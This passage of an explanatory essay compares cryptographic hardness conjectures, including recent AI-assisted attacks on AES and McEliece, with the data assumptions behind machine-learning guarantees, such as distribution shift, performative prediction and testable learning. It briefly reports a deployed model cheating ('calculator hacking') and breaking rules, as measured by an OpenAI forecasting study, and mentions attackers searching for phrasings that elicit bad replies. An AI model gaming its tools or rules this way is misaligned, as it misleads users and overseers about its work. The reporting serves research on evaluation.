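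Mythos's other main result, an attack on a shortened version of the block cipher AES, was much harder to check. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. Mythos sped up the best known attack on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, but the full cipher remains unbroken. Even the seven-round attack requires encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, so nobody can run it. Mythos took about a week to develop the attack, and two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

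A cipher's long record of surviving attacks can discourage new attempts, which are needed to keep that record informative. Claude ended its first attempts on AES early and wrote that there was nothing easy to find because "this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". Anthropic's researcher had to insist several times that the model look for new ideas. A human student might well have reached the same conclusion as Claude and chosen another topic.

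Even a conjecture that has withstood many attacks can't support the security of a scheme if the reduction between them is wrong. Schneier, in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, reproduces a summary of CryptanalysisBench, a set of tests for language models. While building it, the researchers found that models had uncovered an apparently unknown error in the published security proof of an encryption scheme called KINDI.

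### McEliece after 48 years

The hardest recent case to judge concerns one of the oldest public-key schemes, which Robert McEliece proposed in 1978. The public key describes an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can correct errors in transmission. The sender encodes her message and then adds errors on purpose. The key's owner can correct them easily because he knows the code's hidden algebraic structure. To everyone else the code should look random, and nobody knows a fast way to correct errors in a random code.

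The team behind Classic McEliece, the modern version of the McEliece cryptosystem, said in a 2024 forum message, *Structural analysis of McEliece asymptotically better than generic decoding*, that confidence in the system rests on the "long, continuing, publicly documented series of failures to break the cryptosystem". The team has often had to answer claims of progress. In June 2026 Briaud, Lemoine and colleagues (2026) posted an attack with the sentence "This breaks the scheme", which they replaced two days later. The Classic McEliece Team's *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack uses only 2⁶¹⁰* (2026) places such work in a long history of enthusiastic papers on algebraic attacks. An attack that needs 2⁶¹⁰ operations is no threat, since generic decoding, which corrects errors without using the code's hidden structure, already needs far fewer.

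The paper that appeared on 7 August was more serious. In *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem*, Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues (2026) described a "distinguisher", a program that tells a McEliece public key apart from a random one. Its running time, n^(O(log n)), grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, and they proved that it works. They also described a way to decrypt messages, but this depends on unproven assumptions. Ivezic (2026), in *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding*, reports their estimates for the distinguisher as 2¹¹⁴ to 2¹²⁴ operations, depending on the key size, compared with 2¹⁵¹ to 2²⁸⁷ for decrypting a message by ordinary methods. The distinguisher would also need at least 13 exabytes (13 billion gigabytes) of memory.

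Telling a key from random data does not reveal any messages, and the designers had never claimed that it was impossible. The decryption method would matter much more if it worked. Its unproven step must reject the damaged positions in a message, and in partial experiments it rejected all of them in 1,769 of 1,800 trials. But Ghoshal and colleagues could not test the complete method on a code of the relevant kind, because even the smallest suitable example required solving a system of equations with more than a hundred million unknowns. They therefore lacked the small practice instances that are so helpful in factoring.

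The main idea reportedly came from human trial and error, after an attempt to build something else had failed. An OpenAI system then checked the results, improved the resource estimates, drafted some of the proofs and wrote code for the experiments.

Others soon tried to turn the distinguisher into a method of recovering the secret key. Vedenev (2026) posted one on 20 August in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*. Six days later, Apon (2026) argued in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack* that the method counted the same information more than once and would take over 2¹⁵⁰⁰ operations against the largest keys. Vedenev changed the method and says that Apon's objections do not apply to the new one. In the paper's November revision, he estimates that the attack would take about 2⁹⁰ to 2¹⁰¹ operations.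 Saarinen (2026), in *Bit Operation Cost of “Holdout” Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece*, estimated about 2¹²⁷ to 2¹⁴⁵ for a related attack, which is below the level NIST requires for every key size. Both estimates depend on unproven assumptions and leave out the work of moving data in and out of memory, which could be very large.

Firmer evidence comes from a set of public McEliece puzzles with cash prizes that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi ran until May 2024. The institute labelled each puzzle by how much computation a crude exhaustive search would take, and by the deadline nobody had solved any labelled above 83. Vedenev has since solved the puzzles labelled 173, 249 and 253. Saarinen solved five more, including the one labelled 252 in about six minutes on a laptop, and the institute's own scripts confirm his solutions. Saarinen (2026) reports that a language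 model discovered the shortcut he used. However, his method works only for certain unusual choices of code, and he does not think that in its present form it threatens the ones in Classic McEliece.

Nobody has recovered a full-size Classic McEliece key in 48 years of attacks, but experts now disagree about whether the scheme is as strong as its designers claimed.

### What survival proves

Factoring provides the best case for trusting a hardness conjecture. For almost fifty years, people who wanted money, fame or other people's secrets have had reason to look for a fast method, and none is publicly known for ordinary computers. In *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?* (2025), on the blog *Computational Complexity*, Lance Fortnow points out that recent cyberattacks have succeeded without breaking the encryption. He finds this puzzling because computers have become good at chess, translation,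 protein folding and many other problems that once looked intractable.

Fortnow suggests that machine learning succeeds by finding a compressed description of data that keeps the structure and discards the randomness. Cryptographic data look entirely random, so a learning program finds nothing to compress. He calls this only the beginnings of a theory and says the matter is "still a big mystery".

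His suggestion applies best to programs that learn from samples of encrypted data. Saarinen distinguishes that older approach from a newer one, in which a language model searches the algorithm itself for mathematical weaknesses. An encrypted message may look random even though the published algorithm has plenty of structure. Public-key schemes need some structure, because the key's owner must be able to do easily what is hard for everyone else. The attacks on Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK all exploited such structure.

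One argument against trusting a hardness conjecture is that few people study any single problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) notes that the main archive for cryptographic research received about 2,300 papers in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers and perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. A group that small can miss an attack, as HAWK illustrates. Saarinen observes that its designers already knew most of the ingredients of the attack that defeated it.

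Governments may also know of attacks that they keep secret. By 1974, IBM's designers of DES, the American encryption standard of 1977, had discovered a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis. They kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency, and academic researchers did not publish it until around 1990. The designers had used the technique to strengthen the cipher, but outsiders could not have learned from the lack of published work that it existed.

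Cryptographers rely on a conjecture's record of surviving attacks because no proof of hardness is in sight. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, and mathematicians still don't know which one we live in. In Algorithmica, any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In Heuristica, some of these problems have hard instances, but people almost never encounter them. In Pessiland, typical instances are hard, but nobody can generate hard instances together with their solutions, so there are no one-way functions. Minicrypt has one-way functions, and therefore secret-key encryption and digital signatures, but two strangers cannot agree on a secret over a public channel. In Cryptomania they can, because public-key encryption is possible. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica.

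Most experts believe that we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. AI Frontiers gives a good reason to be more confident in one-way functions than in public-key encryption. Many different ways of scrambling data seem hard to reverse, and it would be surprising if all of them failed. Public-key encryption depends on a handful of highly structured problems, some of which could fail together.

Bayes' rule helps to weigh a single conjecture's record. *The McEliece cryptosystem* (Bernstein, 2025) reports that 48 per cent of the 69 submissions to NIST's first post-quantum competition have since been broken, so even odds are a realistic starting point for a new scheme. How much survival should raise those odds depends on how likely attackers were to find a break if one existed. That likelihood depends more on the attackers' number, skill and methods than on the number of years. HAWK passed two years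 of expert review and then lost half its effective key size in 60 hours. A scheme that survives several years of attack by AI models capable of this will have earned more trust than one that survived for the same time before such models existed.

People can remain exposed long after an algorithm is broken, even if everyone accepts the break at once. NIST estimates that replacing an algorithm throughout the world's computer systems takes 10 to 20 years.

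## What is assumed about training and deployment data

The standard theorem for testing a learning system assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), but it needs no hardness conjecture. "Independent" means that no example makes any other more or less likely, and "identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same distribution D.

### What 10,000 test examples establish

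Suppose a developer has finished training a diagnostic model and tries it on n new examples. Let e be the model's true error rate on D, and let ê be its error rate on the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem from 1963, limits the probability that the two differ by t or more:

Pr[|ê − e| ≥ t] ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

For 95 per cent confidence, she sets the right-hand side to 0.05. With n = 10,000 this gives t ≈ 0.0136, so her measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. Halving that margin would take four times as many examples.

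The result holds for any distribution, and the developer does not need to know anything about the patients or how the model works. The proof does not rely on unproven mathematics, so the only doubt is whether the examples are i.i.d.

The scans may not be independent, even during testing. If the 10,000 scans came from only 100 patients, and the model was always right or always wrong on all of a patient's scans, the developer would effectively have 100 independent examples and a margin of about 14 points. She must also choose the model before she tests it. If she tries 1,000 models on the same 10,000 independent scans and keeps the best, a margin of about 2.3 points is wide enough to cover all of them.

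A careful developer can avoid both mistakes, but she has much less control over what happens after the test. D can be any distribution, but the theorem applies only if later patients are also drawn from D.

### When the patients change

Suppose the model makes errors on 2 per cent of patients in group A and 32 per cent of patients in group B. Group A makes up 90 per cent of the test data, so the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5 per cent. Using Hoeffding's inequality, the developer expects a true error rate between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. A clinic where half the patients belong to group B then buys the model. The error rate there is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 32 = 17 per cent.

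The theorem was correct because it described only the error rate on D, and the clinic's patients come from a different distribution. More testing on D would not have helped, because a million test examples would shrink the margin to 0.14 points but leave it centred on 5 per cent.

This is distribution shift, a difference between the distribution a system was trained or tested on and the one it is used on. In the clinic only the inputs changed, and the right diagnosis for any particular scan stayed the same. A developer who had recorded each patient's group and knew the clinic's mix could have predicted the 17 per cent by giving the group B results more weight. Her estimate would have been rougher, since only 1,000 of her test patients were in group B, and reweighting could not have helped with a group that was missing from the test.

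The right answers can also change while the inputs stay the same. A new strain of a disease might produce familiar symptoms but need a different treatment, or the people who label the examples might change their standards. If a model gives a yes-or-no diagnosis with a 5 per cent error rate, and the right answer is then reversed for one patient in ten, chosen at random, the error rate rises to 14 per cent even though the scans look the same. Reweighting the old results doesn't help because some of the old answers are now wrong, so the developer needs new ones.

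*Available Guardrails* (2026) compares the two kinds of shift in systems that may decline to answer when they are unsure. One test used CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, some of which the assistant cannot handle. When such requests rose to 30 per cent of the total, only 75.3 per cent of the answers the system gave were right. Reweighting with the exact new proportions raised this to 93.5 per cent, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. A change in the right answers did more damage. At a severity of 5 per cent, newly labelled examples restored accuracy to 91.3 per cent only by roughly halving the number of requests answered. At 10 per cent, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

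In practice, it is often unclear which kind of shift has occurred. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* describes models that predicted which psychiatric patients would return to hospital. Most did worse at hospitals other than the one that supplied their training data. Patients' characteristics differed between hospitals, but reweighting the data to correct for this barely helped. A likely explanation is that patients with the same record had different risks at different hospitals, though reweighting also works badly when two hospitals have few similar patients.

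### Four hospital systems after launch

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. One system made 1.24 million predictions, the most by any of the four. Nobody retrained the models or changed their alert thresholds, so any change in performance had to come from their surroundings.

The study's two main measures were AUROC and the calibration slope. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks match the real ones. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

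| Task | AUROC before launch | AUROC after six months | Slope before launch | Slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Predicting sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Supporting diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Predicting outcomes from CT and MR scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

All four systems had met their acceptance criteria before launch. Calibration usually failed first. In the first six months, the deterioration model's AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. Someone checking only how well the model ranked patients would have noticed little change, even though the wards were already receiving misleading risk estimates.

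The decline had little to do with the patients' age, sex and other characteristics. It was much more strongly associated with missing and late data: recent vital signs were more often absent, for example, or laboratory results were still pending when the model ran. A developer who had carefully compared the old and new patients could have concluded that nothing important had changed. Direct evidence of a failure was also delayed, because the hospital took up to eight weeks to learn the true outcomes in the outpatient clinics.

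These results show associations and do not prove cause. Kopanitsa is the study's only author, all four systems belonged to one organisation, and the paper does not name them, so outsiders cannot easily check the findings. However, the size of the decline is not unusual. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a meta-analysis of intensive-care models, found that AUROC was on average 0.037 lower at new hospitals than in the original validation. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, so a particular hospital can infer little from the average about what to expect.

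It is also hard to guess which changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan et al., 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate deploying a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for troponin, and this caused no detectable shift. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered a blood test for BNP, and the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but models did not transfer as well in the other direction.

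### Forecasting how a chatbot will behave

The developer of a chatbot can measure some of this shift, because it has records of what users ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counted how often the replies broke the rules. After the release, they ran the same grader on the model's real conversations and compared the rates. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

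The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They were more useful for the types of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially.

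The largest forecasting error was for a form of cheating the researchers call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2. To learn why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same test setup, which removed any difference in what users were asking. Most of the error remained, and it came from differences between the test environment and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently in the test. With a perfect copy of the environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

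This is more encouraging for a developer than the hospital results, because she can improve a test environment. But it also means that "the same distribution" has to cover more than users' messages. When a model searches the web or runs programs, D includes everything those tools might return. The researchers also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so their forecasts are less informative about those uses.

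### When the model changes its own data

The hospitals in Kopanitsa's study might have changed their record-keeping even if nobody had installed a model. In other cases the model itself causes the shift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants whom its model rates as risky. The higher interest makes those applicants more likely to default. The paper therefore replaces the fixed distribution D with D(θ), the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts).

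Their paper includes a toy model of a biased coin, which can be adapted to the bank. Suppose that when the bank forecasts a 50 per cent default rate for a group of applicants, 70 per cent of them default, and that each extra point in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the actual rate. The bank retrains its model, forecasts 70 per cent, and sees 75 per cent default. It retrains again, forecasts 75 per cent, and sees 76.25 per cent default. The forecasts settle at about 76.7 per cent, where they match the actual default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining would produce the same model.

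A stable model does not necessarily have the smallest error. To minimise the average squared error of its forecasts, the bank would have to forecast a default rate of 90 per cent. That forecast would drive more customers into default, raising the real rate to 80 per cent. The forecast would be ten points too high, but defaults would be more predictable, so the squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170.

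Retraining always settles if people react weakly enough, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the distribution can move for a given change in θ, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss (the formula that scores the model's mistakes), and β limits how quickly the loss's slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two candidate models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, all starting points lead to the same stable model. If it is 1 or more, retraining can fail to settle.

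A navigation app shows how that can happen. Suppose all drivers avoid any road where the app predicts a jam and crowd onto any road it predicts will be clear. Every prediction is then wrong. If the company retrains the app on the latest traffic, the app's predictions for each road alternate between "jam" and "clear" forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that even where retraining eventually works, people use an out-of-date model in the meantime.

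The condition on ε replaces one empirical assumption with another. To rely on it, the bank must know how strongly its customers react, but Perdomo and colleagues expect that the bank usually won't know D(θ). They also assume that D(θ) never changes, so the same model would produce the same distribution whether the bank introduced it this year or in ten years.

If even a few people react to a model's predictions, the resulting error can exceed the sampling error that Hoeffding's inequality bounds. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds for data that change in response to predictions, and illustrates one with the records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. A job centre might use a model to decide who gets training, which would change how long those people stay unemployed. Within two weeks, 1,816 of the records (3 per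 cent) had changed. If the changes were reactions to a model, the model's average loss on the whole population could exceed its loss on the sample by up to 0.30, on a scale where forecasting 50 per cent for everyone scores 0.69. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this and the reactions for 0.29. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error but not the effect of the reactions, as long as the same share of people reacted. The bound covers the worst case, so the real gap may be much smaller.

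A 2048-bit number is just as hard to factor when every bank relies on it as when one person does. Wide use gives attackers more reason to look for a fast factoring algorithm, but it doesn't affect whether one exists. A credit model, however, can become less reliable as more lenders use it. One small lender that adopts it has little effect on default rates, but if every bank adopts it, an applicant whom it rates as risky can't get a cheaper loan elsewhere, which can affect whether they default. Evidence from a small trial therefore becomes less informative as more banks use the model.

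### The assumption that nobody can write down

Hoeffding's inequality helps a developer measure a model's errors, but it doesn't explain why training produces a good model. In the worst case, training fails even though a good model exists. Suppose someone labels a million examples with a cryptographic function that looks random but is quick to compute with a secret key. A modest neural network could compute every label correctly if its parameters contained the key. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient training method could find those parameters, or even do noticeably better than guessing on new examples, because that would provide an efficient way to tell the function from a random one, which is impossible. The conjectures behind encryption therefore imply that some simple rules can't be learned in practice, even from perfect i.i.d. data.

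Yet neural networks do learn to recognise speech, translate text and read scans. Kosoy concluded from this, in an interview with Petillo about her research programme, that the real world must have some property that makes it learnable. Since the same methods succeed with text, sound and images, she expects this property to be very general and to have a simple mathematical description. She suggests that it may involve how the world divides into parts and how events at different scales of space and time can be treated separately. But nobody has a mathematical description that covers the networks in use. The existing results deal with networks of two or three layers, or depend on other simplifications.

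Without such a description, it is hard to say what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that infinitely many functions can fit the training data and differ elsewhere. Which one a network learns depends on details such as its architecture and training method, in ways theory cannot yet predict. Kopanitsa cites a pneumonia detector that had learned to use signs of which hospital an X-ray came from. That rule works as long as the hospitals with more pneumonia stay the same, and an ordinary test on data from the same hospitals would not expose it.

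Programs that detect deepfakes (AI-faked images, video or sound) may have a similar flaw. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested publicly available detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024. Their AUROC was 45 to 50 per cent lower than on the academic collections where researchers had first tested them, and many did no better than guessing. They had perhaps learned patterns found only in those collections. The new fakes were still detectable. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) tuned a simple method more carefully and reached 81 per cent accuracy on the same material, close to the best commercial detector's 82 per cent.

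Inputs unlike the training data matter most for AI safety. Kosoy argues that protection against dangerous AI will require systems that plan better than people do, which takes them far outside the human writing used to train language models. She considers it extremely unclear whether such a system would keep the good behaviour it learned in training. A safety theorem would need an assumption about how that behaviour carries over to new situations.

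An assumption must be stated precisely before anyone can attack it. The factoring conjecture specifies which numbers are supposed to be hard to factor, but "the world has whatever structure neural networks need" doesn't specify which tasks have that structure. If a network fails on a task, a defender of the assumption can reply that the task lacked that structure. Success on many tasks gives engineers good reason to try the next one, but they can't use it to predict where the method will stop working.

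## Which assumptions about data can be refuted by data

A clinic can quite easily refute the empirical claim that a diagnostic model still makes errors on 5 per cent of patients. The claim is precise, and a few hundred cases are enough if the clinic later learns the right diagnoses. The objection that empirical assumptions are hard to refute doesn't apply to claims like this one, but it is much more reasonable for claims about failures too rare to observe or answers that nobody has checked.

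### Betting against a claimed error rate

An auditor can test the claim by betting against it with play money. She starts with one unit and bets on each diagnosis at odds that would be fair if the error rate were 5 per cent. If she suspects that the rate has risen to 10 per cent, she bets so that her capital doubles after each error (0.10/0.05 = 2) and is multiplied by about 0.947 after each correct diagnosis (0.90/0.95). If the claim is true, her average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) = 1, so on average her capital neither grows nor shrinks.

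She might still get lucky, but by a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, the probability that her capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. Suppose she plans to stop as soon as she has c units. Her average final capital is then at least c times the probability of getting that far, and fair bets can't raise the average above the one unit she started with. If her capital reaches 100, she can therefore reject the claim at the 1 per cent level.

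If the true rate is 10 per cent, the logarithm of her capital grows by an average of 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln 0.947 ≈ 0.0207 per patient. Since ln 100 ≈ 4.6, she needs about 220 patients to multiply her capital by 100. She can check her capital after each patient and stop at any time, because Ville's inequality covers the whole sequence of bets. Someone who repeated an ordinary 1 per cent significance test after every patient would eventually reject the claim even if it were true.

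This refutation takes far less skill than breaking a cipher, but unlike an attack on factoring, it can't be completed until patients have been misdiagnosed and the correct diagnoses are known. By the time the auditor rejects the claim, about 22 patients have received a wrong diagnosis, twice as many as there would be if the claim were true. In Kopanitsa's outpatient clinics, the correct diagnoses took up to eight weeks to arrive. A clinic with 20 patients a day would see the 220 patients in 11 days, and could diagnose another 1,100 before it had all their outcomes.

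### Testing for shift without labels

*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews ways to bet against the i.i.d. assumption without knowing the distribution. The auditor scores each example by how much it differs from the others, then ranks the newest among all those seen so far. If the examples are i.i.d., the newest is equally likely to take any rank. *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024) adds that, under the same assumption, successive ranks are independent (after some care with ties), so the auditor can set fair odds on each.

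She might double her capital whenever a new scan ranks among the strangest tenth, and multiply it by 8/9 otherwise. These odds are fair because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. If the clinic replaces its scanner and three new scans in ten now fall in the strangest tenth, her capital should reach 100 after about 37 scans. She doesn't need any diagnoses to do this. Her choice of score limits which changes she can detect, and a lasting change gradually stops looking strange as the new scans join the old ones in the ranking.

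Passing such a test is evidence only about the data so far, and a long run of good results can delay the next alarm. Suppose the auditor who bets on errors watches 1,000 patients while the error rate is 5 per cent. Her capital falls from one unit to about one eighteen-millionth of a unit. If the rate then doubles, she needs roughly 1,030 more patients to reach 100 units, instead of the 220 she would need starting from one unit.

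Vovk discusses a remedy, a version of a procedure from industrial quality control called CUSUM. The auditor raises the alarm when her capital has grown a hundredfold from its lowest point, which brings the wait back to about 220 patients or fewer. But because each new low resets the starting point, a false alarm is certain eventually, though she can limit how often false alarms occur. She also has to keep betting for as long as the clinic uses the model.

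### What the inputs leave open

The test on scans can show that something has changed, but not whether the model has become less accurate. A very simple model might diagnose a disease whenever a scan shows a shadow. In the developer's data, 100 of every 1,000 patients are sick, and 90 of these have a shadow, as do 90 of the 900 healthy patients. The model therefore misdiagnoses 10 sick patients and 90 healthy ones, an error rate of 10 per cent. At a new clinic, 500 of every 1,000 scans show a shadow.

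Perhaps the disease is more common at this clinic and produces shadows just as it did before. Or perhaps half of the people with a shadow are sick, as before, and this clinic sees more people with shadows.

| Per 1,000 patients | Developer's data | Clinic, if the disease is more common | Clinic, if a shadow means what it did before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a shadow | 180 | 500 | 500 |
| Sick patients | 100 | 500 | 256 |
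| Wrong diagnoses | 100 | 100 | 256 |

The scans are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone whether the error rate is 10 per cent or 25.6 per cent. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) uses these two kinds of shift as an illustration and proves the general point. The developer can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on new data only if the training data, the new inputs and her assumptions about the shift together leave just one possibility for how the right answers depend on the inputs. So no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works for every kind of shift.

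Inputs that were missing from the training data are the extreme case. If 30 per cent of the clinic's patients have a condition that the developer never saw, her data are consistent with all of them having the disease and with none of them having it. Any prediction the model makes for one of these patients would be right in one case and wrong in the other.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied which assumptions are enough for a method to succeed in a new setting when it learns from labelled training data and unlabelled data from that setting. Two of these assumptions are that the inputs have similar distributions in both settings, and that some single rule in the class the learner considers works well in both. They proved that dropping either assumption can make success impossible, even if the right answer for each input stays the same.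 Unlabelled data can provide evidence against the assumption that the inputs are similar, but testing whether one rule works well in both settings also requires some labelled data from the new setting.

Even when a learner's assumptions are very strong and all true, the number of examples it needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Ben-David and Urner describe such cases in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. They also found settings where most of these examples can be unlabelled, which makes them much cheaper to collect.

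### Failures too rare to count

Labels are less useful when failures are very rare. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) for small p. This drops to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, but she needs further evidence to claim a smaller upper bound.

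With 10,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 3,300. At that rate, a chatbot that has 10 million conversations a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer needs 3 million clean trials, and a person or program has to judge each one. If an automated grader makes a mistake once in 10,000 conversations, its mistakes will far outnumber the failures it is supposed to find.

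AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, raises this problem when discussing methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Some of these methods come with proofs that a system will, for example, be honest in all but a fraction ε of cases. That may be good enough for a system that answers homework questions, but not where one error could cause large-scale harm. AISI asks whether researchers can restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases.

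The 3/n limit also requires the trials to come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive in use. An attacker who tries thousands of phrasings until one works is not sampling from any distribution the developer tested. Such a search can easily refute the strong claim that no request can produce a bad reply, because one bad reply is enough. The weaker claim that ordinary users will hardly ever see a bad reply is much harder to test, and one example does not refute it.

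### Working out which assumption failed

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. A prediction follows from a group of assumptions, including some about the instruments, so even when the prediction is clearly wrong, the physicist learns only that at least one of those assumptions is false.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, give an example from machine learning. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a learning algorithm will come within one percentage point of the best rule in some class, as long as the examples have a particular distribution. A developer tests the resulting model on fresh data and finds an error rate of 25 per cent. She cannot tell from the error rate alone which of two explanations is correct. A nearly perfect rule may exist that the algorithm missed because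 the examples did not have the assumed distribution, in which case she should distrust the algorithm. Or the examples may have had that distribution and the algorithm worked as promised, but even the best rule in the class is wrong at least 24 per cent of the time. In that case she should look for a richer class of rules.

Reductions make it much easier to identify a false assumption in cryptography. Suppose a program forges signatures in a scheme whose security proof assumes that factoring is hard. A cryptographer can use the reduction to turn it into a factoring program and run it. If the new program outputs factors at the rate the proof predicts, the assumption is false for numbers of that size. If it doesn't, there must be a mistake in the proof or the program, or the forgery used a method outside the definition of security. When a model misdiagnoses a patient, there is no general procedure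 for turning the error into evidence against one particular assumption about data.

Developers can sometimes isolate a cause by experiment. OpenAI's researchers traced most of the error in their "calculator hacking" forecast to the test environment, which they could do only because they had both the model and its real conversations. It is better still to test an assumption before relying on it, separately from the model's overall success.

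### Checking only what the proof needs

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed a way to do that, which others now call testable learning. Their main example is learning halfspaces. A halfspace is a rule that multiplies each of a patient's n measurements by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Many hospital risk scores work like this. Some of the labels in the data may be wrong, so the learner aims for an error rate within ε of the best halfspace's.

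If the learner assumes nothing about the distribution of the measurements, every known method for reaching this goal takes exponential or nearly exponential time in n. Much faster methods exist if the measurements follow a standard Gaussian distribution, meaning that each one follows a bell curve and all are independent. This assumption can't be fully tested, because no finite number of examples can rule out every distribution that differs substantially from a Gaussian. Even with n yes-or-no measurements, checking that all combinations are equally likely takes on the order of 2^(n/2) examples. For 100 measurements that is about 10¹⁵ patients, more than a hundred thousand times the world's population.

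The learner's proof requires only that the data don't bunch up or spread out too much in any direction, so the data need not be Gaussian in every respect. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan showed that data meet this requirement if certain moments are close to those of a Gaussian. A moment is the average of a product of measurements, such as x₁, x₁² or x₁x₂³, and its degree is the number of factors in the product.

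1. For each measurement, estimate how often it takes extremely large values. If any of them does so too often, decline to answer.
2. Draw fresh examples and throw away the few with extreme values.
3. Compute every moment up to a certain degree, and compare it with the Gaussian value. The average of x₁ should be close to 0, the average of x₁² close to 1 and the average of x₁⁴ close to 3. If any moment is too far off, decline to answer.
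4. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of limited degree to the labelled examples and use it to make predictions.

The last step works because, on data that pass the test, some low-degree polynomial closely imitates each halfspace.

Data can pass a test of its low-degree moments without being Gaussian. Consider a measurement that is 0 two thirds of the time and otherwise either √3 or −√3, with equal probability. Its average is 0, its average square is 1 and its average fourth power is 3, the same as for a standard Gaussian. The first moment that differs is the sixth, which is 9 instead of 15. If the proof that a learning algorithm works uses only moments up to the fifth degree, it also holds for this measurement.

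Rubinfeld and Vasilyan set two requirements for a test and a learner used together. The first, composability, is that for every distribution, there is only a small probability that the data pass the test and the learner still misses its goal. The second, completeness, is that the data probably pass if the assumption is true. Without completeness, a test that rejected all data would qualify. When both requirements are met, the user doesn't have to trust the distributional assumption, though she still needs the examples to be independent draws from a single distribution.

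For halfspaces and Gaussian data, the test and the learner together take time n^(Õ(1/ε⁴)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Later researchers reduced the exponent to Õ(1/ε²), which matches the best known learner without a test, so checking the assumption adds little to the running time. These algorithms are efficient in the theoretical sense, since their running time is polynomial in n for any fixed ε, but they are impractical. With 100 measurements and ε = 0.1, n^(1/ε²) is 10²⁰⁰, ignoring the hidden factors.

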